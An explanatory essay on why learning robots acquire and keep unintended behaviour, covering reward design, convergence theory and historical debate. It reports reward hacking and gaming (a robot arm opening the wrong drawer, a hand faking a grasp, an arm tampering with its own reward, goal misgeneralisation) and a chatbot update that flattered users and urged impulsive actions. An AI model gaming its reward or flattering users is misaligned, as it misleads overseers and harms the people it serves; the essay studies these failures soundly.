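# Why learning robots may keep behaviour their designers did not want

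## How a robot learns from experience, and where the difficulty was first seen

A learning robot is a machine that gets at least part of its behaviour from data, which can be recordings of people doing the task, scores for its own attempts, or both. Engineers use learning for tasks whose rules they cannot write by hand, such as folding an unfamiliar shirt. Because nobody wrote down the resulting behaviour either, the builders find out what the robot has learned mostly by watching it, and some of that behaviour may be unwanted. If the robot keeps learning after it starts work, unwanted behaviour can appear after the last test, and it can persist despite attempts to train it away.

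A simple, invented example is enough to define the terms. A hospital robot carries medicines and linen from the stores to the wards, and the hospital wants it to use the service corridor. After some months, the robot has learned to cut through a ward, past the beds, because that way is shorter.

The robot's *state* at any moment includes where it is, which doors are open, who is in the way and what it is carrying. Its cameras and other sensors pick up only part of this, and engineers call that part the *observation*. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) treat the observation as the full state, and say in a footnote that they do this for convenience. An *action* is what the robot does next. For the delivery robot, that might be a speed and a turn. For the two-armed robots that Amin and colleagues use at the company Physical Intelligence, it is a set of joint positions, fifty times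 a second.

The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. Robot builders write it π(a | o), the probability of action a given observation o. In current robots it is usually a neural network, a very large formula whose adjustable numbers change during training. Physical Intelligence's model has about four billion of these numbers in the part that handles images and language, and 860 million in the part that handles movement. A network that turns camera images and an instruction in words into movements is called a *vision-language-action model*. The shortcut through the ward exists in the network only as a tendency, spread over many numbers, to make a left turn at the ward door more likely than going straight on, and not as an explicit instruction.

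Finally, the *training signal* is whatever training adjusts the policy to satisfy. It may be a demonstration, a reward, or a correction from a person who steps in.

### Demonstrations and rewards

In *imitation learning*, a person does the task, often by steering the robot remotely, and training adjusts the network until it responds to each recorded observation with something close to the recorded action. A porter might drive the delivery robot down the service corridor forty times. This gives the robot a competent start, but Amin and colleagues point out that a policy that only copies can at best equal its demonstrations. Its errors also compound. A small slip takes the robot somewhere no demonstrator went, which makes its next action more likely to be wrong, and the robot drifts further off. *SOP* (2026), which describes a system for training fleets of robots online, similarly notes that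 no fixed set of recordings can fully anticipate the situations a robot's own policy will lead it into.

A robot that learns by imitation also copies whatever the demonstrator happened to do. If a broken lift blocked the corridor on two of those forty days and the porter took a shortcut through the ward, the training data includes that shortcut.

*Reinforcement learning* puts a score in place of the example. The robot acts, a *reward* r follows each step, and training shifts the policy toward actions that bring more reward over the whole run. In symbols, the aim is to find the policy π that maximises

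J(π) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T],

where T is the last step and E stands for the average over all the runs that the policy might produce, since chance enters both through the policy and through the world. There are several procedures for this, Q-learning and Sarsa among the classic ones, and the choice affects where a learner ends up.

The reward that Amin and colleagues use can be applied to the hospital example. It subtracts 1 for every step until the run ends, then subtracts a large penalty if the run failed and nothing more if it succeeded. A person only labels the run a success or a failure. Suppose that the service corridor takes 240 steps and the ward takes 180. Successful runs then score −240 through the corridor and −180 through the ward. The reward has no term for patients, so the ward route is the better policy by the only standard that training applies, and a learner that finds it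 is working correctly.

When an attempt is judged only at the end, it is unclear which of its many actions deserve the credit. The usual way to work this out is with a *value function*, an estimate of the reward still to come from a given state. To judge an action, training adds the rewards over the next few steps to the value of the state the robot then reached, and subtracts the value of the state it started from. The result is the action's *advantage*: how much better things went than expected. Amin and colleagues train a second network to estimate the value, which under their reward amounts to predicting how many steps remain until success. They use it to mark each recorded action as having a positive or negative advantage, and give the policy that mark as text alongside the camera images. The policy thus trains on bad attempts as well as good ones, and when the robot is put to use, the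 mark is set to positive. When a human takes over to correct the robot, the human's actions are automatically marked positive. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always give good corrections, though they also write that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality.

### Frozen, retrained in batches, or learning on the job

Robots differ in whether their policy keeps changing once they start work. A *frozen* robot runs a network whose numbers no longer change. It can still make mistakes in situations its training didn't cover, but its rule for choosing actions stays the same, so testers who find a fault can reproduce it.

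Many developers freeze the policy only between rounds of *batch retraining*, in which they collect recordings from robots at work, train a new version, and send it out. For Physical Intelligence's late-2025 system, the team runs the current policy on a task, labels each attempt, sometimes intervenes, and adds all of this to the task's data. It then retrains the value network and the policy on everything gathered so far. By the company's measurements, the method more than doubled the rate of successful completions on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failures. One round was often enough for a clear gain. The robots made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours, and assembled boxes that a factory used for real packaging.

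In every round of that loop, both networks start again from the original pre-trained version, because Amin and colleagues found that this helped to avoid drift. A bad habit from round two therefore cannot carry over to round three through the networks' weights, but it can return through the data set, which keeps the earlier attempts.

An *online learner* keeps learning from its own experience while it works. In *Autonomously Learning to Visually Detect Where Manipulation Will Succeed*, Nguyen and Kemp (2012) put a PR2, a wheeled research robot with two arms, into a test house at the Georgia Institute of Technology, where it learned to operate six devices (drawers and light switches). From fewer than 150 of its own trials per device, the robot learned to predict from a camera image where a push or pull would succeed. When a later attempt failed, the robot detected the failure, added it to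 its examples, retrained, and tried again with the new predictor. It never needed more than two attempts in any of the 110 test trials.

In 2026, researchers scaled up this kind of learning. In *SOP* (January 2026), robots stream their experience to a central learner and receive updated policies, though the system still depends on human interventions or on rewards written for each task. *Learning While Deploying* (May 2026) applies reinforcement learning to a whole fleet. Training starts from data that people collected and continues on the robots' successes, failures and recoveries at work, along with occasional human interventions.

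The October paper *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes up to 96 robots that improve one shared policy while they keep working. Online learners usually keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience that training draws on repeatedly. This system's buffer holds only successful runs, and old ones eventually drop out. Training copies the actions in those runs and none from failed runs. When a run fails, the system takes up to three seconds of what the robot saw shortly before the failure, searches the buffer for the most similar stretches of successful runs (typically ten), and trains on those more often. Across five tasks, the final policies succeeded in 93.3 to 99.2 per cent of trials on robots that had contributed no training data. The success rate on a phone-packaging task rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent.

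These are developers' reports on their own systems, and the word "deployment" can mislead. In the 96-robot fleet, operators judged every run and reset the scene afterwards, so conditions were very different from those of a robot working alone in a hospital at night. Still, by late 2026 many robots were changing as they worked and passing the changes on to each other.

Suppose the hospital trains a fleet of delivery robots by this scheme, and a person marks each run as delivered or not delivered. If a robot makes a delivery by going through the ward, its recorded turns go into the shared buffer like those from any other delivery. Training then uses them as examples for every robot in the building to copy, unless the person marking the run knows about the ward and counts the run as a failure.

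### Turing, Wiener and Samuel

Much of this was described in writing before there were robots to demonstrate it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly by punishment and reward. Whatever shortly preceded a punishment signal should become less likely to recur, and whatever led up to a reward should become more likely. This is recognisably reinforcement learning. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

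Turing expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though able to some extent to predict what the pupil would do. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer wants a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment. He also saw that a teacher using reward and punishment alone can convey roughly no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. The espresso robot is a good modern example. A run may last 200 seconds at fifty commands a second, so the robot receives a single judgement of success or failure for as many as 10,000 commands. Turing proposed adding other channels, such as orders in a language, and the worded instructions and human corrections in current systems partly serve that purpose.

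Turing went on to describe learning as a search for a form of behaviour that will satisfy the teacher. He thought that very many forms probably would, and he saw this as a reason to search at random, since a random search would then soon find one. This is a drawback for the hospital, because if the only signal is whether the parcel arrived, going by the corridor and going through the ward satisfy the teacher equally well. The route the robot settles on may then depend on which it tried first.

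Turing wrote that learned processes do not give a hundred per cent certainty of result, because "if they did they could not be unlearnt". As strict logic this is doubtful, since a frozen network can always give the same output for a given input and still change when someone retrains it. But the remark does identify a conflict between two things people want from a learning machine. They want it to keep good lessons reliably, and they want to be able to remove bad ones, but the same adjustable numbers hold both. Turing did not discuss how hard it might be to remove the bad lessons.

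In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, granted that people may in principle come to understand any machine they make. He worried that this understanding may arrive long after the machine has finished its task, when criticism is no longer useful. His evidence was a checkers program that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed it. He argued that stopping a machine requires information about what it is doing as well as a switch, and that with a fast machine "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He concluded that if people cannot step in once a machine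 has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

The checkers program is weak support for the larger claim, because someone who loses a board game to a machine can still unplug it. A delivery robot also moves at about walking pace, so a nurse can see it coming and stand in its way. Wiener's argument applies better to how the robot learns than to how it moves. The manager sees that deliveries have become quicker, and by the time a ward complains, the robot may have completed months of successful runs using the shortcut.

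Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* in September 1960, four months after Wiener's article appeared there. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* quotes him as writing, "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic". He wrote that it has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". The version of this denial quoted in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* includes the words "Wiener, to the contrary". Samuel argued that any intentions the machine seems to show are either the programmer's own, specified in advance, or subsidiary ones that the machine derives from them by rules the programmer also specified.

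Samuel is right that there is no magic and that someone specified the rules. But the programmer of the delivery robot put in only a learning procedure and a reward. The experience came from the hospital, where there was a shorter way through the ward. Turing had already distinguished the fixed rules that determine how a learning machine responds to its history from the rules that learning changes, which he described as humbler and only temporarily valid. Samuel's claim holds for the fixed rules. The shortcut is one of the rules that learning changes. The machine can derive it faithfully from what the programmer specified, even if the programmer would have rejected it.

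Samuel did not change his mind. In comments sent to the mathematician P. R. Masani, he called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and objected to "flaying the computer for man's failings" (Samuel, 1981). He has a point about blame, since a person chose the reward that left the patients out. But it was early to judge Wiener's forecast, because few if any robots were learning on the job in 1981 and his warning had hardly been tested.

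## What makes a learned behaviour unintended

The training signal rewards the delivery robot's shortcut through the ward, although the hospital's designers did not want it. In other cases, the signal gives the wanted behaviour a higher score but the robot still learns something else, or the signal gives the wanted and unwanted behaviour the same score.

All of these are *unintended behaviour*, meaning behaviour that a robot learned and its designers did not want, whether or not the training signal favoured it. This term is broader than the better-known *reward hacking*. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of first-hand cases, use *reward hacking* when an agent discovers an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) objects that the phrase unfairly blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed signal,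 which is close to Samuel's complaint about blaming computers for people's failings. Calling the behaviour "unintended" avoids assigning blame and leaves open how the robot acquired it, which the remedy depends on.

### A signal that rewards the wrong thing

The best-measured robot case is *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, October 2026), in which researchers trained a simulated robot arm to open a middle drawer while the drawer above it stood partly open. The reward came from Robometer, a *reward model*, which is a network that takes eight frames of a run and the instruction and estimates the probability that the robot succeeded. Before this training, the arm opened the right drawer in 17.2 per cent of runs and pulled the upper one instead in 14.1 per cent. The training raised successes by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Robometer's reward caused the increase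 in wrong-drawer failures. When the researchers repeated the training and changed only the reward, basing it on the simulator's own record of whether the middle drawer had opened, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

An engineer watching the success rate would have seen the robot improve, and an overall test of Robometer would also have been reassuring. Given one success and one failure from the untrained policy, Robometer scores the success higher 85 per cent of the time. When the failure is a wrong-drawer run, that falls to 54 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The overall figure is high because the arm makes no progress in many of the failed runs, and those are easy to score low.

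Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that penalises departures from the starting policy. If p₀(τ) is the probability of a run τ before training and r(τ) is its score, the best policy under that penalty produces the run with probability

p(τ) ∝ p₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Runs that score well become more common at the expense of runs that score badly. As a simplified illustration, suppose training doubles the weight of every success and every wrong-drawer failure, and leaves the remaining 68.7 per cent of runs alone. Once the shares are rescaled to add up to 100, successes go from 17.2 to 26.2 per cent and wrong-drawer failures from 14.1 to 21.5. Both grow because both outscore the runs they replace. The wrong drawer never has to score higher than the right one.

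The researchers also used the rule to predict, before training, which of three arrangements would go wrong in a second task, stacking a cube next to a decoy. Stacks of the wrong cube rose from 20 to 69 per cent in the predicted arrangement and did not rise in the other two. They also ran the drawer policies on a physical Franka arm without further training. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 per cent of trials with the starting policy to 24.2 per cent with the Robometer-trained one. Even the trained policy opened the right drawer in only 17.5 per cent of trials, so this is a bad habit in a robot that was poor at the task. It is unclear how common such habits are in better robots. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey published a month earlier, says the question of how far developers can optimise a robot policy against a learned score before the score stops tracking the task is "largely undeveloped".

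A robot can also learn unintended behaviour when a person replaces the reward model. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which people judged video clips of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp objects. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

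A robot may also take a long time to discover an exploit of this kind. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), a simulated arm learns to reach targets in a space that contains one small region where it can tamper with its own reward. The arm rarely discovers this through random movement, but it does so consistently once a target falls inside the region. A robot that keeps learning at work keeps receiving new targets, so a clean record over the first months is weaker evidence of future good behaviour than it seems.

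### A signal that leaves the choice open

Suppose the hospital does take off points for disturbing patients, but trains the robot while the ward is empty for repainting. "Take the quickest way" and "take the quickest way that disturbs nobody" then earn the same score, so something other than the reward determines which one the robot learns.

In a classic video-game experiment, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, and the agent became good at getting there. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the right-hand end. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*. In a new situation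 the agent keeps its skills but scores badly, because it acts as if it were maximising a reward R′ that differs from the intended reward R. The designers had specified the reward correctly, but on the training levels the same behaviour maximised both R and R′.

In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, the standard agent still collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. However, an agent running to the right will often hit the coin by accident, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent of levels, so the coin itself seems to have had little influence on the standard agent's behaviour.

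Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But a designer can add such levels only after realising that the agent might confuse the two goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tries to remove the need for that foresight by changing the training objective. *Regret* is the gap between the reward the agent got in a given environment and the best it could have got there. A rare level in which R and R′ differ barely affects the average reward, but it can determine the worst-case regret. The paper shows that goal misgeneralisation can persist when training approximately maximises average reward, but not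 when it approximately minimises worst-case regret. Existing regret-based methods did better in its grid worlds, though they did not always find the policy that the theory requires.

It is hard to predict which of the tied behaviours a learner will pick. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, gave 108 agents similar choices and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They also trained most of these agents on one object and then on another. The features an agent came to favour in the first stage still influenced its choices after the second, even when those features played no part in the second task. These agents were trained in toy mazes,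 but if the result carries over to robots, the way a robot breaks a tie will depend partly on what it learned earlier for a different task.

### A coincidence that looks like a cause

A delivery robot backs up a metre just before an automatic door opens on a timer. The robot gets through, and training attributes some of that success to backing up.

In 1948 the psychologist B. F. Skinner described a similar effect in pigeons in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*. He put hungry birds in a cage where a hopper offered food at regular intervals, whatever they were doing. Six of the eight birds developed a distinct habit. One turned counter-clockwise, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage. Skinner proposed that each bird had happened to be making some movement when food came and so repeated it more often, which made the next food more likely to arrive during the same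 movement. One bird took to hopping from side to side. After Skinner stopped the food, it hopped more than 10,000 times before the habit died out, and the hopping returned when he resumed the timed feeding. He stopped the food until the hopping died out again, and when he resumed feeding, the bird developed a different habit, walking about the cage.

Later researchers recorded pigeons' behaviour more systematically and found much less variety. Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, review the main studies. In nine experiments by Timberlake and Lucas, nearly all the birds turned and circled away from the hopper after eating and came back partway through the interval. They tended to behave in much the same way near the hopper even when they lost the food by standing there in the last three seconds of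 the interval, which is hard to explain by accidental reward. On this reading the pigeons were foraging, and the timed feeding brought out movements typical of their species. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection* quotes Skinner as still "quite sure of my original observation", which he said he had repeated many times. López-Tolsa and Pellón (2025), in *Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior*, take a middle position. They argue that the feeding schedule induces certain behaviours, and that closeness in time to food can then strengthen them even if they do not cause the food to arrive.

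The pigeons are therefore doubtful evidence for the mechanism they made famous. Learning machines are a simpler case because they have no foraging instincts, and many of their algorithms are designed to credit whatever came before a reward. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020) describes game-playing agents that receive rewards and penalties for what other players do, and calls them "susceptible to superstition". In response, the developers had the agents learn from more experience at a time, so that coincidences were more likely to cancel out. A robot that learns from 150 attempts of its own has much less of this protection. Good measurements of superstition in physical robots seem to be lacking.

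### Lessons from users

A nurse who wants her linen sooner might steer a delivery robot through the ward until it learns to go that way by itself. The robot has learned what she taught it, but its designers don't want it to take that route.

A well-known example that only partly fits the definition is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that within hours Tay was parroting users and eventually producing racially and politically charged conversation of its own. A spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users, and Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). According to the Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Microsoft creates human like chatbot* (2016), anyone could tweet "repeat after me" and Tay would repost the message, which is copying on request and involves no learning.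 Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*, written for a course there, says that Tay also used people's replies to refine its conversational model. Only tweets that resulted from this process fit the definition.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a better-documented case, an update to GPT-4o that the company had to withdraw. GPT-4o is a language model that people used through ChatGPT, not a robot. OpenAI trained the new version separately, rather than updating the model continuously, then tested it and released it on 24 and 25 April 2025. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

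OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It thought the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. As in the drawer experiment, the model did well on the usual checks, with good results on the standard evaluations and a seemingly positive response from the small group of users who tried it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but no release test tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model. By Sunday 27 April it was changing the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

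### Hard cases

In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move so unconventional that Go players thought the operator might have made a mistake, as its developer David Silver recalls in Dharna and colleagues' collection. The move was surprising and helped AlphaGo win, but it was not unintended, because the designers wanted a program that won at Go and did not want to restrict how. The same would be true of a delivery robot that discovered a quick route through an unused basement. Designers often can't say what they want until they see it, so in practice a behaviour is unintended if they would reject it once they understood it.

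People may also disagree about whether a habit is desirable. The day shift might like the robot to announce itself at the door, while the night shift wants it silent. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that OpenAI acknowledged no single default behaviour could suit all of its 500 million users. The definition depends on what the designers want, so if they meant the robot to adapt to each shift, both habits are intended, and the fault would be using the daytime announcement at night and waking patients. This gives the designers a lot of authority, and calling a behaviour "intended" does not justify it, because they may intend something that is bad for everyone else.

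Other habits are welcome until circumstances change. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a designer, Alice, whose robot must reach a pot of gold and should prefer dirt paths. She never thinks of lava, so her reward leaves it out, and the robot drives into it. If the hospital turns a storeroom on the robot's approved route into an isolation room, the habit of taking that route becomes hazardous, though nothing in the network has changed. It is sensible to call the habit unintended from the day the designers would stop wanting it. The robot then needs correcting, even though the learning was not at fault.

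### Malfunctions and lost skills

If the robot veers into the ward because a wheel slips, the veering is caused by a fault and is not learned. One way to check is to load the same policy onto a robot in good working order and see whether it also veers.

A malfunction can, however, affect what a robot learns. Another simulated task in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* imitates sensor failures in legged robots. When the robot moves fast and its contact forces pass a threshold, the faulty sensor adds a bonus of ten times the force to the reward. The learner that received this bonus did worse at the intended task than one that did not. Repairing the sensor would stop the false reward, but the policy it had shaped would remain in the network.

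A lost skill is different, because the robot can no longer do something and has not necessarily learned anything in its place. Langosco and colleagues separate lost skills from wrong goals by counting different outcomes in CoinRun. An agent that dies or gets stuck has failed in capability, while one that misses the coin and reaches the far end has pursued the wrong goal. Their formal version compares how probable the agent's path τ is under two explanations. The first treats the path as competent pursuit of some reward, and adds up p(τ | R) over possible rewards R, each weighted by how plausible it was beforehand. The second treats the path as the result of an arbitrary policy with no goal, and takes the same kind of weighted sum over such policies. If the first sum is larger and the agent earns little of the intended reward, the diagnosis is a wrong goal. Outside small examples the sums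 are too large to compute, so engineers have to judge by eye.

An observer can misjudge why an agent behaves as it does. The *Roller Champions* developers tried giving their agents a small reward for skating on the wall, and the agents stopped playing the game. Someone who saw only the matches might have concluded that the agents had forgotten how to play, but training had taught them to collect the wall-skating reward.

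## What convergence theorems do and do not guarantee

Further learning will eventually rid a robot of its unwanted habits if three conditions hold. First, the learning converges, meaning that the robot's estimates or policy settle on a fixed result as it gains experience. Second, that result is the best one for the training signal. Third, the training signal matches what the designers want. In that case, the hospital only has to wait for the delivery robot to stop taking its shortcut through the ward.

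The last premise fails whenever the signal favours the unwanted behaviour, as it did for the arm that learned to open the wrong drawer. The first two premises are mathematical claims. A well-known proof establishes both for one simple kind of learner, but working robots meet few of the proof's conditions.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa both keep an estimate Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. It stands for the total reward the robot can expect if it takes a in s and then carries on. Suppose the robot takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in a new state s′. Q-learning then makes this change:

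Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_b Q(s′, b)].

The *step size* α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the old estimate. The *discount factor* γ makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones, unless it equals 1. The term max_b Q(s′, b) is the highest estimate among the actions available in the new state, whether or not the robot goes on to take that action. Sarsa, whose name abbreviates "state, action, reward, state, action", uses the action a′ that the robot really takes next:

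Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)].

The same experience can raise an action's estimate under Q-learning and lower it under Sarsa. In an invented example, the delivery robot loses 1 point per step, with γ = 1 and α = 0.1. It takes the shortcut by turning in at the ward door, an action whose current estimate is −121. Once inside, the best action has an estimate of −100, but the robot makes a random move with an estimate of −140. Q-learning uses the best action's estimate, so its target is −1 − 100 = −101 and the estimate for turning in rises to −119. Sarsa uses the random move's estimate, so its target is −1 − 140 = −141 and the estimate for turning in falls to −123.

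*Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) uses the term *off-policy* for algorithms that may update their estimates from hypothetical actions the robot did not take. Q-learning is off-policy, while Sarsa is *on-policy* because it learns the value of what the robot actually does, including random moves.

Which behaviour is best for the training signal can depend on whether the robot keeps exploring. Singh and colleagues give a three-state example with a choice between two actions. For a learner that always acts as well as it can, the first action is worth 75.8 and the second 74.9. If half of the learner's moves are exploratory, the first is worth 58.6 and the second 58.8, because the first leads to a state where a stray move loses a lot of reward. They point out that a robot exploring a dangerous environment might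 do better with an on-policy method, which takes into account losses from its own exploration.

### The theorem for a learner with a table

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates of Q-learning converge, with probability 1, to the correct values for the best possible policy. A robot that then picks the highest-valued action in each state behaves optimally. The proof requires the following:

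- There are finitely many states and actions, and the learner keeps a separate entry for each pair in a lookup table. The average reward and the chances of reaching each next state depend only on the current state and action.
- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- Rewards stay within fixed limits, and the step sizes for each pair shrink at the right rate. Their sum must be infinite and the sum of their squares finite: Σα = ∞ and Σα² < ∞.

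Convergence happens because discounting shrinks errors. Suppose the worst error anywhere in the table is 10 and γ is 0.9. The target for an update contains an estimate of the next state's value, which is wrong by at most 10, and discounting cuts that to at most 9. Each entry therefore moves, on average, towards a number within 9 of the true value. Once the learner has updated every entry often enough, the worst error approaches 9, then 8.1, and so on towards zero. This result is the best support for the hopeful argument, because it applies from any starting values, so no early mistake can last for ever if the conditions hold.

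*Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (Tsitsiklis, 1994) extends the theorem to more realistic conditions. Its proof allows a robot to choose its next action based on past experience, as any useful robot does, which the earlier proof implicitly ruled out. It also allows parallel processors to work from outdated estimates, as a fleet of robots sharing one table over a slow network might, provided that old information is eventually discarded. The proof still assumes a finite table and endless trials.

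Sarsa needs one more condition to reach the same optimum. It learns the value of its own behaviour, including its random moves, so the probability of making those moves has to fall to zero. Singh and colleagues proved convergence for policies that keep trying everything infinitely often but become fully greedy in the limit, meaning they always take the highest-valued action. A robot can do this by acting at random with probability c/n on its nth visit to a state, where c lies between 0 and 1. Singh and colleagues also note that a learner adapts more and more slowly as its exploration fades, while one that keeps exploring stays adaptable but never settles into optimal behaviour.

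### How a working robot breaks the conditions

The theorem's finite table is impractical for a robot that relies on a camera. An image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades of grey, can take more than 10 to the power of 24,000 different forms, so the robot would almost never return to an entry it had already filled in. Engineers could instead divide the hospital into a few hundred squares, but then an empty ward and a ward full of sleeping patients might share an entry, and what happens next would depend on information missing from that entry. The theorem also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same odds of leading to each outcome, but a hospital hires staff, moves beds and repaints wards, which can change those odds.

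The robot can't meet the second condition either. It makes a finite number of trips, and nobody wants it to drive towards the stairs even once, let alone endlessly. A robot that has come to prefer the ward may also rarely try the corridor. Watkins and Dayan accept that their condition may seem strong, but add that under the theorem's assumptions "no method could be guaranteed to find an optimal policy under weaker conditions". The theorem also describes a limit, so it gives no time by which the habit must be gone.

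A designer may have a good reason to break the rule on step sizes. The step sizes must add up to infinity, so that the learner can move its estimate any distance and overcome any past mistake. Their squares must add up to a finite number, so that the effect of chance dies out. A step size of 1/n on the nth trial meets both requirements and makes the estimate a plain average of everything the learner has experienced. A constant step size meets only the first, but it is the natural choice for a robot that has to keep up with a changing hospital.

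### Why settling makes unlearning slower

Suppose a robot's habit earned a reward of 1 on each of 1,000 trips. The hospital then corrects the reward so that the habit earns 0. To keep the sums simple, assume the reward is immediate and the robot's estimate of the habit's value depends only on that reward.

A learner that averages all its experience has an estimate of 1 when the reward changes, and an estimate of 1,000/(1,000 + k) after k more trips. The estimate takes 1,000 trips to fall to a half and 9,000 to fall to a tenth. A learner with a constant step size of 0.1 multiplies its estimate by 0.9 on each trip, so its estimate drops below a half after 7 trips and below a tenth after 22.

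The robot may change its behaviour sooner than that, because it only has to rate something else more highly. If the corridor's estimate is 0.6, the averaging learner switches after 667 trips and the other learner after 5. The averaging learner's delay grows with the age of the habit, so a habit with 10,000 rewarded trips takes ten times as long to correct. The computer scientist Humphrys explains that a single new sample can't change the average much once the learner has taken many.

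The constant step size also has a drawback. If a route earns 1 on a random half of its trips and 0 on the rest, the averaging learner's estimate converges to 0.5. With a constant step size of 0.1, the estimate keeps fluctuating, typically about 0.11 above or below 0.5, however long the robot works. If another route is worth 0.45, the robot will sometimes prefer it, even though it earns less on average.

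The theorem also allows compromises, such as a step size of 1/n^0.6, which shrinks more slowly than 1/n. After 1,000 rewarded trips, this learner would need only about 44 more to halve its estimate. After a million, it would need about 2,800. The delay still grows because the theorem requires step sizes that eventually become tiny, which slows unlearning. A designer who knows when the reward changed can reset the step sizes and restart the averaging, but somebody has to notice that the habit needs unlearning.

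Modern robots seldom keep a separate step size for each state, so these figures don't transfer directly. But training on stored data can produce the same averaging. If a system trains repeatedly and evenly on every trip it has ever recorded, its best estimate of the habit's reward is again 1,000/(1,000 + k), whatever step size it uses. Dropping old trips from the replay buffer shortens the delay, much as a constant step size does.

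### When a network replaces the table

Because a table of camera images is hopeless, robots estimate values with a formula whose adjustable numbers, or *weights*, serve all states at once. In the simplest version, *linear function approximation*, the designer describes each state and action by a list of features φ(s, a), and the estimate is a weighted sum of them:

Q(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + …

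A neural network is a more flexible formula of this general kind that learns its own features. Experience in one corridor improves the estimates for similar corridors. But correcting one estimate now changes others, so the errors may not shrink as the proof requires.

*Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) gave the classic demonstration that Q-learning's weights can grow without limit under linear approximation. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the example, five outer states all lead to one inner state under the policy whose value the learner is trying to estimate, but the training data includes each state equally often.

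*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) contains a smaller example that a reader can check by hand. The first of two states leads to the second, which leads back to itself. The reward is always zero, so the true value of both states is zero. The learner has a single weight, θ, and estimates their values as θ and 2θ, respectively. The discount factor is 0.99.

When θ = 1, an update from the first state compares its estimate, 1, with a target of 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, so it raises θ. An update from the second state compares 2 with 1.98, so it lowers θ slightly. A system that runs by itself spends nearly all its time in the second state, so the decreases outweigh the increases and θ correctly approaches zero. But if 99 per cent of the training data comes from the first state, the average update adds about 0.97αθ to θ, where α is the step size. With a step size of 0.1, θ grows more than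 10,000-fold in 100 updates, although the system has never received a reward. In this example, θ grows whenever the first state makes up more than about 4 per cent of the data.

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook calls the combination behind such failures the *deadly triad*: function approximation, learning from off-policy data, and *bootstrapping*, which means updating one estimate from another instead of waiting for the full reward. A robot can end up with lopsided data if its replay buffer was filled under an older policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* states that any two of the three parts are safe together, and contrasts the failure in Baird's example with a backgammon program that learned successfully on-policy, from its own games.

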